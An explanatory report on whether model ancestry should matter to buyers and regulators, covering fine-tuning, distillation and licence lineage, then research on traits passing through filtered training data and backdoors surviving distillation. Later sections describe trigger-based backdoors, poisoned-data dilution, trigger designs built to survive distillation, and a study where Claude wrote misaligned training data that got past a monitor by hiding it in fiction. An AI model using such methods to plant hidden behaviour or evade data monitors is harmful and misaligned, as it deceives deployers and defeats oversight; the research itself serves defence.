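# Should the ancestry of model weights matter in procurement and regulation?

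## What model ancestry is and why buyers and regulators ask about it

An AI language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from the American company Meta, has about 70 billion of them. A developer starts with random weights or another developer's finished weights, then trains the model by adjusting them a little at a time until it predicts its training text well. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. These are called open-weight models, and the main place to find them is the website Hugging Face.

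Training a model from random weights is expensive, so most people who want their own model start from an existing model's weights, train on text generated by an existing model, or do both. A model's ancestry, or lineage, is the record of the models and model outputs used to make it.

Buyers have practical reasons to ask for that record. Cisco, a network-equipment company that publishes a tool for tracing models, says security teams need to know whether a model in use has a vulnerability known in its parent, and compliance teams need to know whether a downloaded model comes with licence obligations. Some regulators' rules allow or bar a model based on who developed it or where, as a US order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek does. Other rules, in force or proposed, require developers to state what a model came from but don't ban any models.

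### Ways of making one model from another

In fine-tuning, a developer takes the saved weights of an existing model, the base checkpoint, and continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The child model starts with all of its parent's weights, and training usually changes them only slightly. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on reducing model storage, builds on the hypothesis that most fine-tunes in a family differ only in a limited subset of their weights. If so, a website could store the base once and keep only the differences for each child. A variant that takes less compute leaves the base unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, an adapter, which works only in combination with the base.

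To quantise a model, the developer stores each weight at lower precision, say 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks a 70-billion-weight model from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. This involves no new learning, so the child model keeps everything from its parent except what is lost in rounding.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest merge is a weighted average. If A and B are the parents' values for some weight, the child gets λA + (1 − λ)B, for a mixing fraction λ between 0 and 1. This gives nonsense unless the parents organise their weights in the same way. In practice that means they need a common base, so a merge has several parents but normally a single grandparent. *Model Merging* (2026) treats a common base as a requirement, and the 27 models in its experiments are all fine-tunes of Mistral-7B.

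Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher without copying any of the teacher's weights. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the software around it picks one. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities p can train the student's probabilities q to match them, typically by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), at each position. If the developer has only the teacher's finished text, the student is trained to give high probability to the tokens in that text, which means minimising −log q for those tokens. The first method provides more information per token, including how the teacher ranked the tokens that were not picked, but it requires access to the teacher's internals or to a service that reveals unusually many of its probabilities, and usually a shared vocabulary.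 The second needs only text, which any customer of a chat service can collect.

Synthetic data is any training data that a model wrote. It includes text used for distillation, where the developer wants the new model to imitate the teacher. A developer may also have a model write test problems or rephrase documents, in which case the new model learns from whatever the text contains, which may reflect much less of the teacher's general manner. Developers can also train on synthetic data unintentionally. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained the base of its V3 model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately including synthetic data, and then found that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A lineage record would not normally show this contribution, because nobody decided to make it.

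Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging are forms of weight inheritance, in which the child model starts from the parent's weights or averages them with others. Distillation and training on synthetic data are forms of data inheritance, in which the child learns from the parent's outputs and need not share any of its weights. The distinction matters because a child that inherits weights also inherits whatever they encode, including things nobody has noticed, while a child trained on outputs can inherit only what those outputs somehow express. Researchers have had to find out by experiment how much a model's outputs express beyond their visible content.

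Definitions of ancestry differ. Cisco's standard counts distillation as "indirect descent". It excludes shared architecture, training data and family name, so Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are unrelated under it, although Meta made both. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of five years of Hugging Face downloads, traces descent through adaptations of a base model, such as fine-tuning and quantisation. Cisco's distinction between distillation and shared training data can be hard to apply, because a file of answers written by a teacher model is also a dataset. Two developers could train on the same file and get different verdicts depending on whether anyone called it distillation. Cisco lists synthetic data among the cases still open.

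### One model as a graph: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering, along with six smaller models that imitate it. DeepSeek built the largest of the six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released on December 6, 2024, according to the licence on its *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Llama model for two to three passes over about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were worked solutions to reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code, and the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.

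At DeepSeek's average of 5,355 tokens per example, one pass through the examples comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. Even three passes come to less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained the base of V3. DeepSeek nonetheless reports that its distilled models outperform the instruction-tuned originals.

The model's teachers are harder to identify than its name suggests. DeepSeek sampled the reasoning solutions from a checkpoint partway through R1's training and kept only the correct ones. It took the remaining examples from the V3 pipeline, partly by reusing V3's own fine-tuning data. It then trained R1 itself on the same collection, so in this respect the finished R1 looks more like a sibling of the Llama model than its teacher. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 had itself learned from an earlier model in the R1 series.

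There are also descendants. DevQuasar, an account on Hugging Face, offers quantised copies at 2 to 8 bits, and the site's model tree lists 48 quantised versions in all. The main edges of the graph are these:

| Parent | Child | What passed | Maker of the parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Weights (all the starting values) | Meta, US |
| Intermediate R1 checkpoint | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Data (about 600,000 reasoning examples) | DeepSeek, China |
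| DeepSeek-V3 and its pipeline | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Data (about 200,000 other examples) | DeepSeek, China |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1 | Weights | DeepSeek, China |
| A model of the R1 series | DeepSeek-V3 | Data (reasoning patterns) | DeepSeek, China |
| OpenAI models | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Data (answers on crawled web pages) | OpenAI, US |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 48 quantised versions | Weights, rounded | DeepSeek, China |

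This model's country of origin depends on which edges are used to assign it. By the weight edge, it is American, because every weight in it began as Meta's. By the data edges, it is Chinese, with a little American text two steps further back. It is also Chinese under the usual convention, which assigns a model to whoever trained it last. For example, the *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database lists only DeepSeek as the developer.

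The same choice changes national statistics. Longpre and colleagues credit a download either to the model's publisher or, under what they call "Recursive Model Attribution", to the developer of its base model. They consider both methods valid. A download of this model adds to China's total under the first method and to America's under the second. American companies that build products on Chinese base models create the opposite case, in which a product with an American name uses Chinese weights.

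### Four concerns that "origin" bundles together

People who object to where a model comes from may have quite different things in mind, and ancestry bears on them to different degrees.

One worry is that somebody with access to the training process could hide a backdoor in the weights, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the backdoor, wherever they run the model. It is less clear whether the backdoor survives the next developer's fine-tuning or passes to a student model through training data.

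Models also have traits that no attacker put there, such as a stable pattern of refusals, a preference or a political slant. Like backdoors, these traits are copied with the weights. They differ from backdoors in intent, which a buyer cannot determine by inspecting the weights. They also need no secret trigger, so anyone who asks the right questions can find them. A slant that a developer trained in to satisfy its own government falls somewhere between such a trait and a backdoor.

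The worry about user data going to a developer's servers is different because it depends on who operates the server, not on the model's ancestry. DeepSeek runs a chat website and a paid programming interface, and whatever a customer types there reaches DeepSeek's machines. It also gives instructions for running its models on the customer's own hardware. Prompts then stay with the customer, because the model's weights are a file of numbers and can't open a network connection. The worry would therefore apply to Llama running on a server in China but not to R1 running on a laptop in Ohio.

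However, a download can contain more than weights. One of DeepSeek's sample commands for starting a distilled model includes a setting that lets code from the model's repository run on the user's machine. Ordinary software review applies to that code. A model acting as an agent with internet access could also send data out by itself, but that would be a backdoor or a trait and would belong with those concerns.

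Finally, ancestry can create legal and commercial dependence on a developer. Licence terms can carry over from a base model to models derived from it, so a user of a model published in China can have obligations to a company in California. DeepSeek released the 70B model under the permissive MIT licence but noted that its base was originally under Meta's Llama 3.3 licence. NVIDIA, which distributes the related 8-billion-weight model, lists both the MIT licence and Meta's Llama 3.1 licence among the terms and adds the line "Built with Llama".

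Such obligations are easy to overlook. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that licences shift from restrictive to permissive over successive generations, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models it audited lacked the full licence text.

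Downloading a model's weights removes most of the commercial dependence on its developer, because the weights keep working whatever the developer does next. But a company that has built its products around one family of models still needs the next version. According to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, Beijing has been weighing curbs on overseas access to China's best models, and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen family, wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models.

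### How common derivatives are, and how many name a parent

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face. Users created 1,145,805 of them in 2025, compared with 100,576 in 2022. The best count of declared parents is somewhat older, from August 2025, when 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%) carried the tag in which an uploader names a base model, according to Jewitt and colleagues. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) had put the share at under 30% that March.

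The 29.6% is best taken as a rough minimum for the share of models that are derivatives. The untagged models include some trained from scratch and some whose parents nobody declared, and these counts do not separate them.

Chinese base models now lead among declared derivatives. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. Part of the gap may arise because Hugging Face counts only models on its own site, while Alibaba runs a rival one. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 of the main open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025.

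Downloads give a sense of what people use. In Longpre and colleagues' data for 2025, quantised models made up 12.2% of downloads, models tuned with adapters or similar methods 8.8%, and merges 1.3%. The data also show that buyers and regulators can learn little from a publisher's nationality. Among models less than a year old, those from unaffiliated users made up 33.8% of downloads and those from international or online groups 23.8%, so more than half of these downloads were of models whose publisher had no listed country. Models from Chinese publishers made up 17.1% and those from US publishers 15.8%.

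Even when a model's parent is recorded, the record is often incomplete. Laufer and colleagues could follow only four types of link (fine-tune, adapter, quantised version and merge), all of which involve inheriting weights. A family tree built from those links can connect DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to Meta's model, but not to the DeepSeek models whose outputs it was trained on. Such a teacher model might still be identifiable if the developer names the training data, but Jewitt and colleagues found that developers did so for only 7.1% of models. Popular models are better documented. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to generate an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software behind a system, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Datasets appeared in 39% of these lists, and the average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness.

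Free-text documentation does not make up for missing metadata. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derived models with known parents. With the metadata tag removed, a search of each model's description found the right parent in 54.3% of cases. Even careful publishers disagree about which model is the parent. DeepSeek lists the base of its 8-billion-weight Llama distillation as Llama-3.1-8B, while NVIDIA lists it as the instruction-tuned version, which has different weights.

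Better records would require considerable effort from developers and buyers, and some rules already depend on where a model comes from. The question is whether buyers and regulators can learn anything about a model's risks from its ancestry that they could not learn by testing the model, or whether ancestry is mainly a proxy for the developer's nationality.

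## Experiments on traits passed through training data

Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's traits from text that has nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A developer can read the outputs and delete anything unwanted before training, but this may not remove such traits. A buyer who inspects the training data may therefore also need to know which model wrote it.

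### A preference for owls, carried by numbers

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave one copy of an ordinary chat model a trait, such as naming the owl when asked for its favourite animal. They did this by fine-tuning the copy or by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. They then asked this copy, the teacher, to continue sequences of random numbers, and filtered out every answer that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format. The filter removed 23% to 38% of the answers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), and Cloud and colleagues kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers and asked it about animals. The student named the owl more often than before, although none of the answers it trained on contained a word.

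Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Their teacher's system prompt began "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." After checking the format of the numbers, they had another model discard any sequence with a plausible link to cats, such as one containing 9 (for nine lives) or 99, 97, 116 (the character codes that spell "cat"). Students trained on the filtered numbers answered "cat" to 67.7% of questions about their favourite animal, averaged over six runs, compared with 2.0% for the model before this training. The runs varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 86%.

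The effect also occurs when the teacher model writes code or worked reasoning instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences. The effect doesn't occur for every trait, and Blank and colleagues could not get a teacher to pass on a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

They explain the successes and the failures in the same way. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Telling the model that it loves cats shifts these activations in a roughly constant direction, much as adding a fixed vector would. The shift makes the model more likely to answer "cat" to questions about animals. It also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. This side effect has no meaning and depends on that model's particular weights. A student model that learns to write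 the same numbers does so largely by learning the same shift, so it also becomes more likely to answer "cat".

To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote numbers, which eliminated nearly all the transfer. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour. For raccoons and the other three animals, adding the corresponding vector to an untrained model did not make it name the animal, so a student had nothing useful to learn.

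### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Call the shared weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step on its own objective, a loss L that falls as the trait gets stronger, and ends up at θ₀ + Δ. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small step, δ, to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. If the steps are small enough, then

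δ · Δ ≥ 0, and to first order L(θ₀ + δ) ≤ L(θ₀).

In words, imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own objective.

Zhang and Chen (2026) give a simplified version that shows why in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let J be the matrix that records how much each imitated output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's step Δ changes the outputs by about JΔ. A student that takes a gradient step to close this gap moves by δ = ηJᵀJΔ, with step size η > 0. Taking the dot product with Δ gives δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Because the teacher's step went downhill on L, the student's step can't go uphill.

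Suppose the teacher and student start as copies of a model with only two weights, a and b. The model's preference for owls depends on a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 1, which also raises its numbers. Training the student to match those numbers raises a and b equally, because both affect the numbers equally. The student now prefers owls a bit more, even though its training data never mentioned them. If the numbers had depended only on b, the teacher's numbers would not have changed, and the student would not have picked up the preference. In a student with a different arrangement of weights, the owl preference might depend on weights that don't change when the student learns to match the numbers.

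The theorem's inequality allows for zero, so starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee any transfer. Zhang and Chen trained small image classifiers to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the weights the teacher had before it learned this confusion, and imitated only the teacher's answers about digits. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, essentially none of the confusion passed to the student. In a narrow network of a simpler design, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as the teacher.

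The theorem also covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the alignment lasts over many steps, using Cloud and colleagues' experimental design. Their digit classifier has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to read digits, and the student learns only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the students classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's training steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that improves digit reading (the average cosine was 0.0075), but they leaned slightly towards it 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed this lean from each step, accuracy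 fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

The theorem applies only to teachers and students that start from the same weights. It doesn't rule out traits passing between models that start from different weights, and researchers have disagreed about whether this happens.

### Whether teacher and student must be related

Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed. Blank and colleagues tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an American open model. Qwen students trained on numbers generated by OLMo named all three animals less often than the untrained Qwen did. When OLMo was the student, tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2% of answers, while cats rose from 1.5% to 1.7% and dogs from 11.9% to 13.2%. Blank and colleagues conclude that the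 preferences did not transfer.

Even belonging to the same product family didn't help the trait pass between models. Training Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the 7-billion-weight model's cat numbers produced changes of −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points, compared with +65.7 points when teacher and student were the same model. A family name is therefore a poor guide to this kind of relatedness, which supports Cisco's decision to exclude family names from its definition of ancestry.

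*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a preference can pass from teacher to student only if the two models share a starting point. On this account, the preference affects the teacher's numbers through internal structures that are essentially arbitrary, like a random code. A student trained on those numbers acquires the preference only if it has nearly the same code.

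Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this claim is too strong. They used small open models, mainly Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, and OLMo models with about a billion. These models come in versions that differ in known ways, such as their initial random weights, the order of their training text or the text itself. For each pairing of teacher and student, they trained many students under different settings. They also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They then counted how many of the other students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

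| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
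| OLMo, same random start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different random start, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The median gains make the difference between same-model and cross-model runs look much smaller than it is, because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls. Of 100 runs between Pythia and OLMo, about 14 beat every control, and about half of those 14 gained more than 2.5 points. Of 100 runs within the same Pythia model, 97 beat every control, and about half of those gained more than 35.3 points.

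Still, traits can pass between models with different architectures. Tang and colleagues counted 774 cross-architecture runs that beat every control. When they shuffled the labels to simulate chance, the count was below 229 in 95% of shuffles.

These results are consistent with the theorem. Its "shared initialisation" means that the teacher and student begin fine-tuning from the same weights, so only the same-model rows in the table satisfy its condition. Two Pythia models with the same random start but a different order of training text already have different weights when fine-tuning begins. Tang and colleagues refute the further claim that transfer needs a shared start.

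Tang and colleagues' results are also easier to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' than they first appear. Blank and colleagues tested three animals with one training recipe, so they could easily have missed an effect that shows up in one run out of seven, usually by a few points. Tang and colleagues tried thousands of combinations of settings and looked for unusually successful runs. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came from students that had trained for so long that their general command of language got worse, which a commercial developer would try to avoid. The OLMo students, however, lost almost none of their command of language.

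Tang and colleagues also found an error in the models' documentation. Some published Pythia variants were described as starting from different random weights but did not, so the researchers had to train replacements. The error occurred even though these models exist for research on such differences.

Relatedness matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In further experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. They screened the text for bears and words associated with them. A preference for bears still passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, an unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

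This channel is less hidden, however, because the student can learn directly that the teacher gives "bear" a higher probability. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names from the calculation, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, and transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia almost vanished. A developer who uses this kind of distillation should therefore check the probabilities as well as the text, whatever the teacher's ancestry.

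It is also unclear whether scrambling the data would remove the signal. Cloud and colleagues found much less transfer when they shuffled the numbers among the answers of GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model. This suggests that the signal is in the sequences. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each one. Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, and OLMo students kept 5% to 36%.

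### The argument that low-rank training causes it

Most of the experiments on open models train the student with an adapter, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix in the base model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This takes fewer computing resources, but it also limits the student to changes along a few directions.

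Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning results from this restriction. In their experiments it disappears under full fine-tuning, where training can change every weight. With adapters, it depends on the rank. Vo and colleagues report that the best rank in those experiments was 8 for cats and 64 for owls. The effect also depends on the system prompt. The Qwen students were trained with Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When Nief and colleagues removed or replaced that prompt for the test, the preference weakened or vanished.

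Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but they interpret this differently. When they added a vector to the teacher's activations, fully fine-tuned students did learn the shift, though less strongly and less consistently. The researchers therefore think full fine-tuning weakens subliminal learning until the preference is too faint to notice.

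Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and ordinary gradient descent. Kitkana and Arora's digit classifiers used no adapters either, so low-rank training isn't necessary for the effect. Nief and colleagues may still be right about much of current practice, since Pythia-160M is tiny by commercial standards and the published attempts with fully fine-tuned 7-billion-weight models have failed.

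If full fine-tuning suppresses the effect in larger models, a buyer has more reason to worry about cheap derivatives than about a major developer's own releases. Longpre and colleagues' download figures probably understate how common adapter-trained models are, because a developer can add an adapter's changes to the base weights before publishing, and the result looks like any other full model.

### Ten generations of students

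The experiments so far involve one teacher and one student. Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives when each student becomes the next teacher. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs that named the owl, then had it write 30,000 number sequences and kept only the answers made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these, had that copy write the next set of numbers, and continued for ten generations. They ran this process three times, each starting from a different owl teacher.

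The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, while the original Qwen model never did in 300 answers. In the first generation of students the rate fell to 55.6%, and by the tenth it was 21.1%, or 38 of 180 answers. Most of the drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers, and each later step lowered the rate much less.

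Vo and colleagues also measured how owl training had shifted the teachers' activations, then checked how far each student's activations had shifted in the same direction. To avoid circularity, they compared each chain with the teachers of the other two. At one of the later layers, the tenth generation kept about 57% of the teachers' shift, and the decline was slowing. A curve fitted to the first seven generations closely predicted the next three. Extrapolating it to generation one hundred gives 45%, though nobody has run a chain anywhere near that long.

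The two measures gave different results when Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt. The tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their activations still shifted towards owls on every question. To test whether the shift could still affect behaviour, they took the average difference in activations between each tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original model's activations. At the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, still without a system prompt.

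A buyer who tested such a student with the wrong system prompt would find nothing. A trait that appears only under Qwen's default prompt won't affect a product that always runs under a different one, but it could appear unexpectedly if a company changes its prompt after testing. Looking inside the model is a more sensitive test, but this version of it required the original owl teachers. An auditor would need to know which trait to look for and have a model that clearly shows it. The auditor can use a record of ancestry to identify which earlier models to obtain.

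The percentages describe favourable cases. Vo and colleagues chose one of the three starting teachers in advance and picked the other two because a large share of their output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight mentioned owls in every answer. In a separate chain, the teacher answered the number task mostly with text, so few answers passed the filter and the trait disappeared.

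All the chains also used a single base model, and every generation restarted from it, so teacher and student were as closely related as they can be. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that if a chain moved from Qwen to Llama to Mistral, most of the trait would disappear at the first change of model.

### Prose, fiction and other data that passes a filter

The relation between teacher and student models seems to matter less when the training data is ordinary writing, which developers use far more often than lists of random numbers. Two papers from 2026, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues) and *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues), report that preferences can pass between model families through filtered prose.

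Aden-Ali and colleagues' method selects a subset of an existing dataset so that a model trained on it acquires a bias absent from the original data. They suggest that transfer through numbers usually fails between different models because each model represents number sequences in its own way. Ordinary language, by contrast, has statistics that all models learn. Tang and colleagues point out that prose can also carry much more meaning than numbers. Some of the transfer through prose may therefore come from tone, emphasis or choice of subject, which a filter for particular words won't catch.

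That would make the transfer less mysterious but no easier for a buyer to detect. It would also weaken the case for treating ancestry as a warning sign. If prose from any sufficiently biased teacher can affect any student, a buyer can take little reassurance from knowing that the two are unrelated, and the teacher's own traits matter more than its relation to the student.

More serious traits can get past more capable filters. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's own model, Claude, produce training examples meant to make a small test model misaligned. The examples had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded given enough attempts, mostly by placing the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

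This was a deliberate attack, and the attacker had access to the defence, so it doesn't show how often harmful data passes a monitor by accident. The stories themselves contained the behaviour, so the attack didn't depend on a hidden code between related models. The result makes the identity and motives of whoever produced the data more important to a buyer, and a record that names only models would leave those out.

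Checking each dataset separately can also miss data that has a harmful effect only when mixed with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that examples with little effect by themselves can create a backdoor once a developer mixes in clean examples of a similar kind. In one test, a small model trained only on the bad examples gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as a model without that training. When the bad examples made up a fifth of the mixture, the rate rose to 16% with the kind of prompt used in those examples, but stayed the same with a normal prompt.

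### From owls to commercial models

Researchers use preferences for animals because they are harmless and easy to measure, and because an untrained model rarely names an owl. The experiments establish two things that do not depend on the choice of owls: a content filter can miss a trait, and traits pass far more easily between copies of the same model than between other pairs of models.

The strength of the effect in a commercial product is harder to estimate. The teachers in these experiments have extreme traits because they are told in a system prompt to think about cats all the time, or fine-tuned to mention owls in every answer. Their students usually train only on that one teacher's output and are then tested without further training. A commercial model learns from many sources and usually goes through further training before release. Vo and colleagues list whether traits survive such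 mixing as an open question.

Measuring only the teacher's own trait can also mislead. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 preferences within a category, such as colours or cities, and measured how the student's probabilities changed for all 30. A teacher told to favour emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher favoured.

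By chance alone, another of the 30 candidates would come out ahead about 97% of the time, so this figure doesn't mean that transfer failed. Students tend to learn the teacher's preference imprecisely, picking up similar ones as well. If the same happens with political or ethical traits, a test for the exact trait found in a parent could miss a related one in the child. All of Zhao and Zhong's pairs shared a base model, so their results provide little evidence about pairs that don't.

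A teacher's behaviour does not fully determine what it passes on. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with probabilities, teachers learned to prefer bears from synthetic documents. First-person documents gave teachers a stronger preference than third-person documents did, but students learned less from the teachers trained on them. It also matters which model is the teacher. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Companies mostly distil large models into small ones, so results from small teachers may not carry over.

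DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, combines Meta weights with training text from DeepSeek's models. Those models have a different architecture, so if the results from small models hold, little would pass through hidden patterns in the text. The Llama model could still learn whatever DeepSeek's models openly wrote, including any political slant in their answers. Subliminal learning is more likely in DeepSeek-R1, because much of its fine-tuning text came from an earlier checkpoint built on the same base model.

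The developer's nationality is irrelevant to this comparison. An American company that fine-tunes a Qwen model on text written by another copy of it creates the conditions in which hidden transfer is strongest. The conditions are much less favorable when a Chinese company trains its own model on text from Llama. To tell these cases apart, a buyer would need to know the exact base checkpoint of both the teacher and the student, but most public records don't name the teacher.

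## Experiments on backdoors in derived models

A preference for owls affects many of a model's answers, but a backdoor has almost no effect until its trigger appears. A developer who makes a new model from a backdoored one may therefore not pass the backdoor on, because the trigger never comes up. For the same reason, the developer may not notice the backdoor or train it away.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is how often the model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and the false trigger rate, which is how often it does so without the trigger. If both are high, the model misbehaves with or without the trigger, so ordinary testing should reveal the problem.

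### Distillation

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, began with six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models, each meant to make the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They trained a clean Llama 2 student to match each backdoored teacher's output probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. When the trigger was present, the teachers answered 10.3% to 93.3% of harmful requests, while the students answered 0.7% to 5.7%. In three of the six cases, the trigger did not make the student more likely to comply.

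Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. De Muri and colleagues found the trigger words in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. A student that almost never sees the trigger is very unlikely to learn how the teacher responds to it.

De Muri and colleagues then considered an attacker who expects distillation and guesses which public datasets developers will use. They designed a trigger that almost never appears in full in ordinary instructions but leaves traces in the teacher's probabilities on them. The teacher's visible answers still look normal. With this design, the attack success rate in Llama 3 students reached about 60%.

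The result depends on which datasets the attacker expects the developer to use. When the attacker planned only for Alpaca, the student answered 23.9% of harmful requests if the developer used Alpaca, 7.8% if the developer used a set of real chat logs and 8.9% if the developer used a set of coding tasks. The last two rates show little sign of a backdoor, because students of a clean teacher also answered roughly 10%. When the attacker planned for all three datasets, the rates were 16.9%, 59.9% and 36.9%, in that order.

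Some of the students also answered harmful requests without the trigger, which made them easy to catch. A Qwen2.5 student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher answered about 21% either way, so it had lost some of its refusals without acquiring a backdoor. A different backdoor made the model answer in French, and students rarely did this without the trigger. They used French in 49.7% to 68.6% of answers with the trigger and in at most 3.3% without it. The Mistral student had the highest rate with the trigger, so this kind of transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share a base model.

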